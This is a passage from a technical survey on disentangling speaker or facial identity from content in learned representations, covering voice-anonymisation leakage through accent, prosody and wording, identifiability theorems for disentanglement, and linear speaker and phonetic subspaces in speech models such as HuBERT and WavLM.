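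ContentVec, a relative of HuBERT, was trained with voice conversion to make its features independent of the speaker, but its EER of only 16.3% shows that much speaker information survived. *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Models via Interpretability* (Li, Zhu and Li, 2025) cites an earlier finding that this training cut speaker identification accuracy from 73.7% to 37.7%. The paper also gives a classifier both the content features and a separate speaker vector, and calculates how much of the classifier's decision rests on the content features. The share was 5.5% for ContentVec and up to 18.8% for a large version of HuBERT. This measure has the same weakness as judging a code by its conversions: the classifier can ignore speaker information in the content features when it has the vector, so a small share doesn't rule out a lot of remaining information.

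Torres and colleagues call their results lower bounds on the information present, because the decoder may not use everything in the code and the verification network may not detect everything in the output. A decoder three times as large left the EERs almost unchanged, at 34.8% for the clusters and 47.7% for the transcription bottleneck, so the decoder's size probably doesn't explain the differences. The verification network's limits matter more for traits such as accent, because a network that relies mainly on the sound of the voice may give them little weight.

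### Kanade and TVTSyn

*Kanade* (Huang, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) returns to AutoVC's approach with newer components. A content branch produces 12.5 or 25 tokens a second from a vocabulary of 12,800, which at the higher rate is about 340 bits a second. A second branch summarises whatever stays constant through the recording in a single vector, the *global embedding*. Training uses no speaker labels and no adversarial loss to keep speaker information out of the tokens. Only the final stage uses an adversarial loss, to sharpen the sound, and it leaves the content branch unchanged.

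The researchers trained networks to recognise speakers from each part of the representation, and did the same for three other systems that separate content from constant features.

| System | Speaker identified, content | Speaker identified, global | EER, content | EER, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACodec | 76.8% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 37.0% |
| TiCodec | 56.2% | 4.3% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| BiCodec | 0.5% | 27.0% | 38.7% | 19.7% |
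| Kanade, 12.5 tokens per second | 0.2% | 78.8% | 44.1% | 6.6% |
| Kanade, 25 tokens per second | 0.3% | 78.6% | 36.2% | 7.0% |

FACodec and TiCodec each have a component for speaker information, but most of that information is in the content tokens, even though FACodec uses adversarial training meant to keep it out. Labelling a component "speaker" doesn't ensure that the network encodes speaker information there, and a wide content branch creates little pressure to do so.

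Kanade does far better, but its content tokens still carry some information about the speaker. At 25 tokens a second, a classifier could name the speaker from these tokens only 0.3% of the time, but the EER was 36.2%, well below the 50% expected by chance. The classifier test can miss this leakage because picking one person out of a large crowd is much harder than deciding whether two recordings match. Halving the token rate raised the EER to 44.1%, as AutoVC's argument predicts, but also raised the word error rate of reconstructed speech from 2.4% to 3.3%.

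When Huang and colleagues removed the global branch, the content tokens had to describe the voice as well. In a version without the final stage of training, word errors rose from 3.5% to 6.1%, and listeners' quality ratings fell from 69 to 24 out of 100. This fits the idea that the global branch leaves the content tokens free to encode words, though the researchers didn't measure how much speaker information the tokens contained after the branch was removed.

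*TVTSYN* (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts or disguises voices in real time. Its content encoder is trained to predict which of 200 clusters HuBERT's features fall into. A bottleneck compresses 512 numbers into 8 and rounds them to one of 4,096 codes. On two-dimensional maps of the codes, each speaker's recordings formed a tight cluster before the bottleneck and a much looser one after it. But removing the bottleneck barely changed how similar the converted speech was to the original speaker's voice. The decoder has a separate speaker input, so it may not have used the voice information that the bottleneck would have removed.

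Disguising a speaker, or *speaker anonymisation*, is a stricter test because it assumes that someone is trying to recognise the speaker. The standard attacker in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) has recordings of each speaker and access to the anonymisation system, and so can retrain a verification network on disguised speech. TVTSyn's EER was 47.6%, close to chance, against an attacker who hadn't done this, but only 14.6% against one who had. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) measures privacy by the lowest error rate any attacker achieves, so under its rule the lower figure applies.

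The retrained attacker may have relied on rhythm or accent rather than the sound of the voice. TVTSyn processes a recording in order and keeps its timing, so rhythm can pass through. Accent can too, since the maps still separated native from non-native speakers after the bottleneck. Quamer and colleagues consider a foreign accent part of the content rather than leakage, because it changes which sounds a person makes and where the stresses fall.

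### Accent, rhythm and wording

*Identity Leakage Through Accent Cues in Voice Anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) measured how disguising a voice affects its accent, using 1,300 recordings in 13 English accents. A classifier named the accent correctly 57% of the time on the original recordings, compared with about 8% by chance.

They also tested whether three kinds of verification network could still recognise speakers in a different collection of recordings. One relies mainly on *timbre*, the characteristic sound of a voice. Another produces accent vectors. The third captures traits other than timbre, such as rhythm and speaking style. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) explains that this third kind learns from speech whose timbre has been altered by voice conversion, so it has to rely on those other traits. In these results, the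 attacker had disguised the comparison recordings too, but had not retrained the networks.

| System | Accent identified | EER, timbre | EER, accent | EER, other habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 (speech to text and back) | 10% | 45.7% | 44.1% | 34.7% |
| B4 (audio codec) | 28% | 49.5% | 44.2% | 32.0% |
| B5 (quantised features) | 8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

B4 looks almost perfect when only timbre is tested, but its EER falls to 32.0% with the third network. Accent explains part of this drop, although the accent vectors alone were much less useful for recognising speakers. B3 removed nearly all the accent information and still had an EER of 34.7%, so rhythm or other habits probably matter more for B3.

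After B5, the classifier recognised 56% of Canadian recordings and none of the Scottish, Irish or South Asian ones. If a system makes everyone sound North American, a classifier will label most recordings Canadian or American and will often be right about the Canadians, even with no information about the speakers' original accents. The figures may therefore not be evidence of the unequal protection that Bakari and colleagues see in them.

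*Prosody*, the pattern of pitch, stress and timing, is harder to assign because it carries both meaning and identity. In "Julia gave me the flowers", stress shows whether the speaker is emphasizing who gave them or who got them. A person's average pitch and speaking rate also help to identify them. In *Preserving Prosody in Speaker Anonymization*, Everson and Ostendorf (2026) tried to keep only the part of prosody that carries meaning. Their system transcribes a recording and speaks the transcript in a new voice, guided by a prosody code. The code was trained partly with an adversarial loss against speaker identification. Listeners matched the results to the intended meaning 94.3% of the time.

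Without the prosody code, the EER was 43.3%. Supplying the code to the language model that plans the new speech lowered it to 19.2%, even though the attacker had not retrained on disguised speech. Supplying it only to the later stage that produces the spectrogram left the EER at 43.2%. The pitch correlation with the original speech was 0.89 in this version, compared with 0.93 when the language model received the code and 0.86 without the code. The later-stage version may be a good compromise, though Everson and Ostendorf don't report a listening test showing that meaning survives in it.

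Wording can reveal a speaker's identity even when none of the sound remains. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SPARC*, using podcast transcripts from over 12,500 speakers. They gave language models a passage of about 200 words and a set of other utterances, and asked how likely it was that the same person had spoken both. When the texts came from different episodes, the two best models had equal error rates of 25% to 29%.

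Some of this could reflect subject matter, since people often return to favourite topics. Within a single episode, where speakers share a topic, the EERs rose to between 32% and 35%, still well below the 50% expected by chance. Even here, a model may partly be recognising roles, since a host asks questions and a guest answers them. Methods that compare numerical summaries of the texts did much worse within an episode, and the EER of one common method rose from 35% to 46%. Speakers were harder to recognise from passages of only 50 words.

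*Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues, 2026) directly compares wording and sound as ways to verify a speaker's identity in disguised telephone calls. The attacker had several utterances from each side of a comparison, and the networks were trained on undisguised speech.

| Utterances | EER, sound | EER, transcript | EER, both |
|---|---|---|---|
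| 5 | 43.8% | 39.6% | 37.2% |
| 10 | 40.3% | 32.5% | 28.0% |
| 15 | 37.6% | 28.2% | 22.6% |

The transcript revealed more about the speaker than the sound did at every length, and the gap grew with more speech. But the disguised sound still carried traces of the speaker's voice. When Garg and colleagues retrained the sound-only network on disguised speech, its equal error rate (EER) with 15 utterances fell from 37.6% to 13.7%, and a better way of combining the utterances lowered it to 7.0%. Tests that use single sentences and an attacker not trained on disguised speech miss leakage through both the words and the voice.

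### Does a way of speaking belong to identity or content?

AutoVC's theory treats content as independent of who is speaking. Accents, speech habits and favourite phrases break that assumption. Let $U$ be the speaker, $W$ the words and $C$ a content code from which a decoder can recover the words. Then

$$I(C; U) \ge I(W; U),$$

because the code can't tell us less about the speaker than the words it contains. If the wording gives any information about the speaker, no code can preserve the exact words and be free of identity. This isn't a defect of a particular encoder, and a narrower bottleneck can't fix it without damaging the words. The same limit applied to the face-swapping example in which one person smiled more often than the other.

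A more reasonable requirement is that the code carry no *further* information about the speaker once the content is known, or $I(C; U \mid W) = 0$. Applying it requires first deciding what $W$ includes. If $W is the spelled words, vocabulary counts as content and accent as identity, but if $W$ is the exact sounds, accent counts as content too.

Designers often make this decision implicitly when they choose a training target. Different pronunciations of a word have the same spelling, so training a network to predict letters favors discarding accent. TVTSyn's encoder is trained to predict clusters of HuBERT features, which depend on how words sound, so its training favors keeping accent. Bakari and colleagues' results are consistent with this. B3, which passes everything through text, removed nearly all accent information. When they gave B4 a new decoder guided by the letters of the transcript,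 accent identification fell from 28% to 18%, though the new decoder may have helped for other reasons too.

No single division between identity and content suits every use. An actor whose voice is being converted for a dubbed film has to keep the same words, may need to keep their timing and emphasis, and perhaps needs to take on the new character's accent. Someone hiding from a person who knows them well might be recognized by their timing, emphasis, accent or choice of words. The VoicePrivacy competitions require systems to hide the speaker while preserving linguistic and emotional content. The podcast and telephone results suggest that a system can't fully do both for a long enough recording if it has to keep the exact words.

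One can instead define content as meaning and let the wording change. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-Form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) transcribed telephone calls, had language models paraphrase them, and synthesised the result in another voice. To make it hard for an attacker to identify speakers by subject matter, they compared recordings of the same person on different topics and recordings of different people on the same topic. With the original wording, the attacker's performance improved with more utterances. Paraphrasing brought it close to chance, and worked better when the model rewrote several utterances together, perhaps because some habits only show across a conversation.

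Paraphrasing to protect the speaker loses some of the meaning. The best paraphraser scored 0.74 on one measure of similarity to the original, where identical transcripts score 1 and small models that failed at the task scored about 0.5. It also cut the average utterance from 9.4 tokens to 5.6. Aggazzotti and colleagues note that sarcasm and particular turns of phrase may be lost, and they didn't test an attacker who had trained on paraphrased speech.

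## When separation can be guaranteed

Defining content doesn't ensure that a network will learn to separate it from identity. Most swapping systems learn from data that contain no examples of correct swaps. Identifiability results give conditions under which such data are still enough to recover the underlying factors, apart from harmless changes such as their order or units.

### The impossibility theorem

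Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone are not enough. Take $d > 1$ independent factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ from the set of possible values of $z$ onto itself with

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \ \text{ for all } u.$$

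The first condition means that changing any one factor changes every entry of $f(z)$, so each entry mixes all the factors. The second means that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$. If a decoder $g$ turns $z$ into pictures, then $g \circ f^{-1}$ turns $f(z)$ into the same pictures, equally often, so we can't tell from the pictures alone which of the two codes is the right one.

The simplest case has two independent factors, say jaw width $z_1$ and smile $z_2$, each following a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Plotted together, they form a round cloud, which looks the same after a 45-degree turn:

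$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Both $u$ and $v$ have variance 1, and their covariance is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$, so they are again independent standard Gaussians.

Rotating the codes can make a swap fail even when the network reconstructs every picture perfectly. Suppose picture P has factors (2, 0) and picture Q has (0, 2). Putting P's jaw on Q should give (2, 2). The rotated codes are $(\sqrt2, -\sqrt2)$ for P and $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ for Q. If the network treats $u$ as identity and $v$ as content, combining P's $u$ with Q's $v$ gives $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$, which is the code for Q, so the swap changes nothing.

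The proof reduces every other distribution to the Gaussian case. It converts each factor to its percentile, then each percentile to the matching Gaussian value, which makes the cloud of points round. It then rotates the cloud with a matrix that has no zero entries and reverses the two conversions.

The theorem leaves open the possibility that training on unlabelled data succeeds. The unmixed code is also a solution, and a network's architecture or training may make the network more likely to learn it. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success depends on such biases and on whether they suit the data. The theorem doesn't apply to systems that use labels, as most swapping systems do.

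It also leaves open whether the factors lie along straight directions. In the rotated code, jaw width and smile still lie along straight directions, though not along the axes, so a linear probe trained on labels could find them. Another mixture turns each point about the centre by an angle equal to its distance from the centre. This also preserves the round cloud, but it bends straight lines through the centre into spirals.

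### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder. Its encoder maps each image to a Gaussian distribution over codes, and its loss pulls the codes towards a standard Gaussian. They trained each variant at six strengths of its extra loss term, with 50 random seeds per setting, then used six disentanglement measures to compare the codes with the true factors.

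On average, the choice of variant explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Variant and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, so a poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

Without labels, it was also hard to tell which runs had happened to work well, because reconstruction error and similar scores did not consistently identify them. Settings that worked well on one set of images helped little on another. They matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time when the measure stayed the same, and 54.9% of the time when the measure changed too.

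Still, some of these models did separate the factors well. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, attribute this to the way the encoder adds noise to each entry of the code separately. This makes different entries more likely to change the picture in perpendicular directions. When they gave the encoder a more flexible noise distribution, one disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on one set of images and from 0.19 to 0.10 on another. The first drop is large even given how much the original scores varied between seeds, but the new noise distribution may also have affected training in other ways.

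### Looking left and looking right

Szabó and colleagues point out that labels showing who is in each picture are enough to isolate identity. If training forces all pictures of a person to share an identity code, that code can't depend on expression, and it must still differ between people for reconstruction to work. The labels don't guarantee that content is isolated too, because of the reference ambiguity that appeared earlier as mirrored viewing angles for cars.

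Suppose two people, A and B, each look left in half of their pictures and right in the other half. An encoder could use +1 for "A looking left" and "B looking right", and −1 for the other two cases. A separate decoder for each person can then reconstruct every picture perfectly. But if A's decoder is given the code for B looking left, which is −1, it draws A looking right.

Most of the extra losses in swapping systems would miss this mistake:

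- The output is a realistic picture of A, so it passes tests of realism and identity.
- The codes have the same distribution for both people, so an alignment loss finds nothing wrong.
- Swapping to A and back mirrors the gaze twice, so the round trip returns the original picture.
- FaceShifter's attribute loss compares the learned codes of the output and the target, and here those codes are equal.

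A separately trained gaze estimator would catch the mistake, because it doesn't rely on the learned code.

Unequal frequencies can help or hinder separation. If both people look left 70% of the time, the mirrored code gives +1 for 70% of A's pictures and 30% of B's, and an alignment loss penalises the difference. If A looks left 70% of the time and B looks right 70% of the time, the mirrored code gives +1 for 70% of each person's pictures, so the same loss favours it over the correct code.

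(The formula in Szabó and colleagues' general proof seems to contain a slip. It gives two equally likely viewpoints the same code, which would make reconstruction impossible. Exchanging the two viewpoints for half of the car types repairs it, and their mirrored-car example is unaffected.)

### Labels that change the factors

A different kind of guarantee comes from an extra observed variable $u$, such as a class label or a position in time. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) assume that $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is one-to-one and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. Given $u$, the $n$ factors in $z$ must be independent of one another, and each must follow a distribution from a broad family that includes the Gaussian, with $k$ parameters that depend on $u$. There must also be $nk + 1$ values of $u$ whose parameters differ in enough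 ways that a matrix of the differences is invertible.

Under these conditions and some technical ones, unlimited data usually determine all the factors, up to their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each.

The 45-degree example shows how the label helps. Suppose that for one value of $u$, jaw width has variance 4 and smile has variance 1. The rotated coordinates then have covariance $(1 - 4)/2 = -1.5$, so they are no longer independent, which rules out the rotation. If $u$ shifts only the means, the cloud stays round and the rotation remains possible. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this case is an exception. They also ran a simulation with five factors and 40 labelled segments that met their conditions. The recovered factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods that ignored the labels failed.

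For faces and voices, the obvious label is the person's name. With two people, $nk + 1$ can be at most 2, so the theorem covers only one factor with one changing parameter. Large speaker collections have enough labels, since ten factors with changing means and variances need only 21 labels. The independence condition is more doubtful because a broad smile narrows the eyes, and pitch and loudness often rise together on a stressed word.

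Using speaker names as labels also fails when a factor has the same distribution for every speaker, because that factor contributes a row of zeros to the matrix, which then can't be inverted. Under this theorem, speaker labels therefore can't identify content that is independent of the speaker, which is usually the kind designers want. A label that changes what people say or do, such as the topic or the scene, would suit the theorem better.

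### Pairs that share content

Paired examples can rule out the mirrored code directly. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, consider pairs $(x, \tilde x)$ with the same content $c$ but possibly different style $s$. One of their theorems concerns an encoder $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x)),$$

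where the entropy $H$ is larger when the codes are more spread out. The first term penalises any style in the code, since style differs within pairs. The second discourages the encoder from discarding content.

They prove that the resulting code is $\hat c = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so it contains all of the content and nothing else. They call this *block-identifiability*, because it recovers the content as a whole, not its separate factors. The proof assumes that

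- a smooth, invertible process produces the picture from continuous factors;
- almost every combination of content and style is possible;
- every style factor has some chance of changing within a pair, including by small amounts;
- the code has as many entries as there are content factors.

Style may depend on content, which Khemakhem and colleagues' independence condition would not allow.

The mirrored system would give opposite codes to A and B when both look left, so the first term would penalise it. But such pairs are rare. Two frames from a video of one person share identity but not expression, so the "content" the theorem recovers from those pairs is identity. Recovering expression requires pairs of different people making the same expression, which rendered characters can supply but ordinary photographs seldom do. In speech, two people can read the same sentence, though the recordings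 still have to be aligned in time.

Pairs can also be artificial, like those ContentVec's training creates by converting voices. If the conversion changes timbre but leaves accent and rhythm alone, both count as content under the theorem. This may be one reason speakers can still be identified from ContentVec's features.

An experiment with rendered objects shows how much the choice of pairs matters. When von Kügelgen and colleagues made pairs by taking small crops of the same picture, the code recorded the background colour almost perfectly, but a classifier could identify the type of object only 14% of the time, which is chance for seven types. When they also distorted the colours, the classifier was right every time. Without the distortion, both crops in a pair had the same background colour, and the encoder had apparently used it in place of the object.

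Even when content is block-identifiable, the content code can carry information about style. In a simulation with five content factors and five style factors, a regression on the content code explained 7% of the variation in style when all the factors were independent, and 80% when style depended on content. Much of the increase is unavoidable because content itself then predicts style, just as a speaker's choice of words can reveal who they are. In another version, where the factors were correlated within each group but not between groups, the regression explained 37%. Content itself carried no information about style in that version, so the trained encoder must have kept some style that an exact solution would have removed.

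### Conditions on how factors change the picture

Some newer results don't rely on labels for the factors or on matched pairs. They instead restrict how each factor affects the picture.

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, give several such conditions. In the strictest, no pixel depends on more than one factor. A weaker one lets the areas affected by two factors overlap as long as neither area contains the other, and another requires the picture to be a sum of separate contributions from the factors. If the true factors and the learned code both satisfy one of these conditions, along with some further requirements, the code recovers each factor up to an invertible map, regardless of how the factors are distributed.

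These conditions suit scenes with several objects better than faces. Identity and expression both affect the pixels around the mouth, which breaks the strictest condition. Skin tone affects the whole face, so the area it affects contains the area affected by a smile. A face is also not the sum of an identity picture and an expression picture.

*Functional orthogonality*, the condition that Simon and colleagues propose, allows factors to affect the same pixels. It requires small changes in different factors to move the picture in perpendicular directions:

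$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

They also assume that $f$ is very smooth and that any interaction between factors is already visible when one factor varies at a time.

Perpendicular changes alone do not guarantee separation. We can describe a ball's position on a field by its $x$ and $y$ coordinates or by its distance and angle from a corner, and both descriptions satisfy the equation. Simon and colleagues therefore add one of two conditions on the factors as a whole. The first is that the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, which excludes the 45-degree example. The second is that they vary within limits and every combination of values can occur. This second condition selects $x$ and $y$ on a rectangular field, because the largest distances occur only at certain angles, but it would select distance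 and angle on a field shaped like a quarter of a ring.

With the orthogonality condition, Simon and colleagues' models recovered up to nine factors far better than unconstrained models did, and they performed about as well whether or not the factors were independent. But the researchers had constructed these data to meet the assumptions. In real faces, widening the jaw and opening the mouth both move the jawline, so they are probably not perpendicular changes. Although Simon and colleagues present the result as a challenge to the impossibility claim, it is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which covers arbitrary ways of producing pictures and allows that extra assumptions can help.

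*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar condition to unpaired collections, such as photographs of men and of women. Content must have the same distribution in every collection, while the distribution of style varies. Small changes in content must also alter the picture in directions at right angles to those caused by small changes in style. Earlier results for unpaired collections required content and style to be independent, or restricted how many features style could affect. One of these results also required $2d + 1$ collections for $d$ style factors.

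The theorem shows that content and style can each be recovered up to an invertible map. In practice, the condition mattered most for style. Without it, a system trained on animal faces turned a tiger into a leopard when only the pose should have changed.

The theorem also assumes that the collections differ enough. Any set of content-style combinations that can occur in every collection and isn't defined by content alone must have different probabilities in at least two collections. A swap between two people doesn't meet this condition, because the set "A looking left, or B looking right" has probability one half in both collections and isn't defined by gaze alone. If the two directions are not equally common, we can divide the gaze angles at their median instead. Perpendicular changes don't help either, since mirroring B's gaze reverses the direction of change but leaves it perpendicular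 to the others.

The argument against mirroring is stronger with many people. Matthes and colleagues prove that a code that separates the factors locally also does so globally if the set of possible factor values is connected. Two people form two separate pieces, so a code can use a different convention for each. If there are enough people for one face to shade gradually into another, an encoder that gives gaze its own coordinate can't switch smoothly from the normal convention to the mirrored one, because the coordinate would stop recording gaze somewhere in between. This may be one reason Naruniec and colleagues got more faithful expressions when they trained on more than two people.

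### Agreement between training runs

Networks trained separately often arrive at similar representations, but that similarity alone doesn't show that they have found the true factors behind the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines these two properties separately. A model has *statistical identifiability* if every optimal training run gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation and perhaps a small error. It has *structural identifiability* if that representation also matches the factors that produced the data.

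Learning the same code in every run doesn't guarantee that the code separates identity from content. When identity A mostly looks left and identity B mostly looks right, an alignment loss could produce the same mirrored code in every run, with A looking left represented the same way as B looking right.

Nelson and colleagues prove that internal representations agree across training runs up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error that depends on how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. The proof assumes that the networks' final outputs agree, but it assumes little about how the data arose. They then compared two separately trained copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Aligning the two only by reordering coordinates and flipping signs left an average mismatch of 38% of the representation's diameter. A rotation with rescaling reduced the mismatch to 21%, and a general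 linear map reduced it to 17.5%, so the networks shared much of their geometry but not their individual coordinates.

Matching the true factors also requires that they be independent and non-Gaussian, that the process that makes the pictures roughly preserve distances, and that reconstruction be perfect. Under these assumptions, an ordinary autoencoder should recover the factors after *independent component analysis*, which rotates the code to make its coordinates as independent as possible. On four sets of images, this step raised the average score for keeping factors in separate coordinates from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. However, Nelson and colleagues used labels to choose the training settings, so these scores reflect favourable conditions.

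### Invertible maps can bend directions

Recovering content up to an invertible map doesn't mean that its factors lie along straight directions. Suppose the content factors are gaze $c_1$ and smile $c_2$, and the network stores them as

$$h(c_1, c_2) = (c_1,\; c_2 + c_1^2).$$

This code loses no information, since subtracting the square of the first number from the second recovers the smile. But with the smile fixed, raising $c_1$ from 0 to 1 means adding (1, 1), while raising it from 1 to 2 means adding (1, 3), so no single vector changes gaze by one unit everywhere without also changing the smile. A linear probe for the smile would also be inaccurate.

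The guarantees therefore differ in what they imply about directions:

| Result | What it recovers | Does each factor have a straight direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues, usual case | Each factor, up to order and scale | Yes, along one coordinate |
| Khemakhem and colleagues, Gaussians with only the means changing | All factors, up to a linear map | Yes, but not necessarily along a coordinate |
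| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Content as a block | Not guaranteed |
| Matthes and colleagues | Each factor or block, up to an invertible map | Only for factors described by a single number |
| Simon and colleagues | Each factor, up to order and scale | Yes, along one coordinate |
| Timilsina and colleagues | Content and style as two blocks | Not guaranteed |

The second row does not guarantee full recovery, but it does guarantee straight directions for all the factors. Even where the table has a "yes", equal steps along a direction do not necessarily change the factor by equal amounts, because the factor's scale may be nonlinear.

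A network can learn to encode content linearly even when no theorem guarantees it. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulation, where style depended on content, a linear regression on the learned code explained 98% of the variation in the true content factors. Their theorem allows a much more distorted code, so the near-linearity must have come from something else, such as the Gaussian data or the loss they used.

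## Identity and content as directions in speech and image networks

The theorems do not establish whether a trained network represents identity and content along separate linear directions, so researchers have to measure this. Speech is convenient for this because each recording comes with the speaker's name, and software can label the sound at every moment.

### Averages by speaker and by sound

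Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied three networks that learn by predicting the next moments of a recording. They expected such networks to represent speakers and speech sounds separately, because who is talking varies independently of what is said. The largest network, CPC-big, represents each 10 milliseconds of speech as a vector of 512 numbers.

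Their recordings covered 40 speakers and 39 speech sounds. They averaged the vectors for each speaker and, separately, for each sound. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, then gave them a set of directions for speakers and another for sounds. They compared directions by the absolute value of their dot product, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. For the top 20 speaker directions, the similarity to the closest sound direction averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26.

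These numbers are less striking than they look, because random directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If the directions were random, the best match among 39 would have an average similarity of about 0.11. A low similarity is therefore informative only if the network could easily have produced a high one.

Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, found that the first two speaker directions in an untrained copy of CPC-big lay very close to the first two sound directions, so training had separated them. In six trained networks, including HuBERT and its relative WavLM, they then removed the speaker directions one by one, strongest first, and measured how much of the variation between the sound averages remained. (If the sounds have a variance of 3 along one direction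 and 1 along another, and the speakers vary only along the second, removing the second direction leaves 75%.) All six networks kept most of the variation. An untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, so architecture may explain part of the result.

Sound recognition also tended to be more accurate in layers where the speaker and sound directions were closer to perpendicular, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across the trained networks. How evenly the sound averages spread across directions predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of 0.94 when the untrained networks and a simple acoustic baseline were included. For recognising sounds, it may matter more that the sound directions are well spread out than that they are perpendicular to the speaker directions.

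### Removing the speaker directions

Liu and colleagues also removed the speaker directions, with the same kind of projection that Zhou and Chen use to remove content from a reference picture. On CPC-big's vectors, a linear probe's error in classifying the speaker rose from 0.45% to 82.30%, while its error in classifying the sound rose only from 25.18% to 25.37%.

Some speaker information remained, since guessing among 40 people would give an error of about 97.5%. Subtracting each speaker's average vector from that speaker's speech, a simpler method than using a subspace, produced most of the effect and raised the error to 76.07%.

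These figures come from speaker directions estimated from the same 40 people who were tested. With directions estimated from 251 other speakers, the probe's error reached only 65.52%, so it still named the right person about a third of the time. Deleting the speaker directions made sounds slightly easier to compare across voices. Errors fell from 4.11% to 3.80% in a test of, for instance, whether one person's "aba" is closer to another person's "aba" or "apa".

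Naowarat and colleagues repeated the averaging method on HuBERT, again with new speakers. A probe identified the speaker 79.9% of the time from the whole code, but only 18.1% of the time from inside the 40-dimensional "speaker subspace" and 54.3% from outside it. A probe could also identify the sound 61.3% of the time from inside that subspace. But deleting the subspace raised the error on sounds only from 12.2% to 12.5%, so HuBERT must hold much the same information about sounds elsewhere. Two subspaces can therefore be nearly perpendicular, and one can be safe to delete, even though both also contain information their names don't suggest.

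A better method and more speakers helped. With 1,172 speakers, reducing the probe's accuracy outside the subspace to 6.9% required deleting 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions, which raised the error on sounds to 17.1%. If a compact speaker subspace works for everyone, these methods did not find it.

### LinearVC converts a voice with one matrix

Kamper and colleagues approached the geometry from the other side, by asking which operations on a network's vectors change the voice. Their system, LinearVC, uses WavLM, which gives 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds, or *frame*, of speech. To convert speaker A into speaker B, it takes 2.7 minutes of speech from each and pairs every frame of A's with the most similar frame of B's, judged by the angle between the vectors. A's frames form the rows of a matrix $X$ and their partners the rows of $Y$. Linear regression then finds the matrix

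$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - XW \rVert_F^2,$$

where the norm adds up the squared differences over all entries. To convert a new sentence, one multiplies its frames by $W$ and passes the result to a separate network that turns WavLM vectors into sound.

The two speakers don't have to say the same sentences, but the pairing works only if a frame's closest match in the other voice is usually the same sound. It would fail on the rotational code from the two-speaker example, where A's "ee" lies exactly on B's "ah". LinearVC's success is therefore evidence that changing the speaker moves WavLM's vectors less than changing the sound does.

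Kamper and colleagues then restricted the kind of map that $W$ could be. They scored the conversions by using a verification network to distinguish real recordings of the target speaker from converted ones. A high EER here means that the conversions are hard to tell from the real voice, and a perfect imitation would score 50%. In the earlier leakage tests, a high EER meant that a recording no longer matched a speaker's voice.

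| Map allowed | Numbers to fit | Word errors | Target-speaker EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (adding one vector) | 1,024 | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Rotation and reflection | 523,776 | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Any linear map | 1,048,576 | 5.4% | 31.8% |

Real recordings had a word error rate of 4.1%, so all three kinds of map kept the words. Kamper and colleagues say the result shows that "just rotating" the features is enough for good conversion. That is true, but a rotation in 1,024 dimensions is very flexible, with over 500 times as many adjustable numbers as a translation.

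### A shared content matrix

They also built a version that separates content from speaker explicitly. They pair one speaker's frames with those of every other speaker, which gives a matrix $X_k$ for each speaker $k$ whose rows contain the same sounds in the same order. They then look for one content matrix $C$ and a separate matrix $S_k$ for each speaker that minimise

$$\sum_k \lVert X_k - C S_k \rVert_F^2, \qquad \text{with } \operatorname{rank}(C S_k) \le r.$$

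The rank $r$ limits how many independent numbers describe the content of a frame. Placing the $X_k$ side by side in one wide matrix turns this into a standard problem that singular value decomposition solves exactly. Conversion undoes the source speaker's matrix and applies the target's:

$$X_{\text{target}} = X_{\text{source}}\, S_{\text{source}}^{+}\, S_{\text{target}},$$

where $S^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square.

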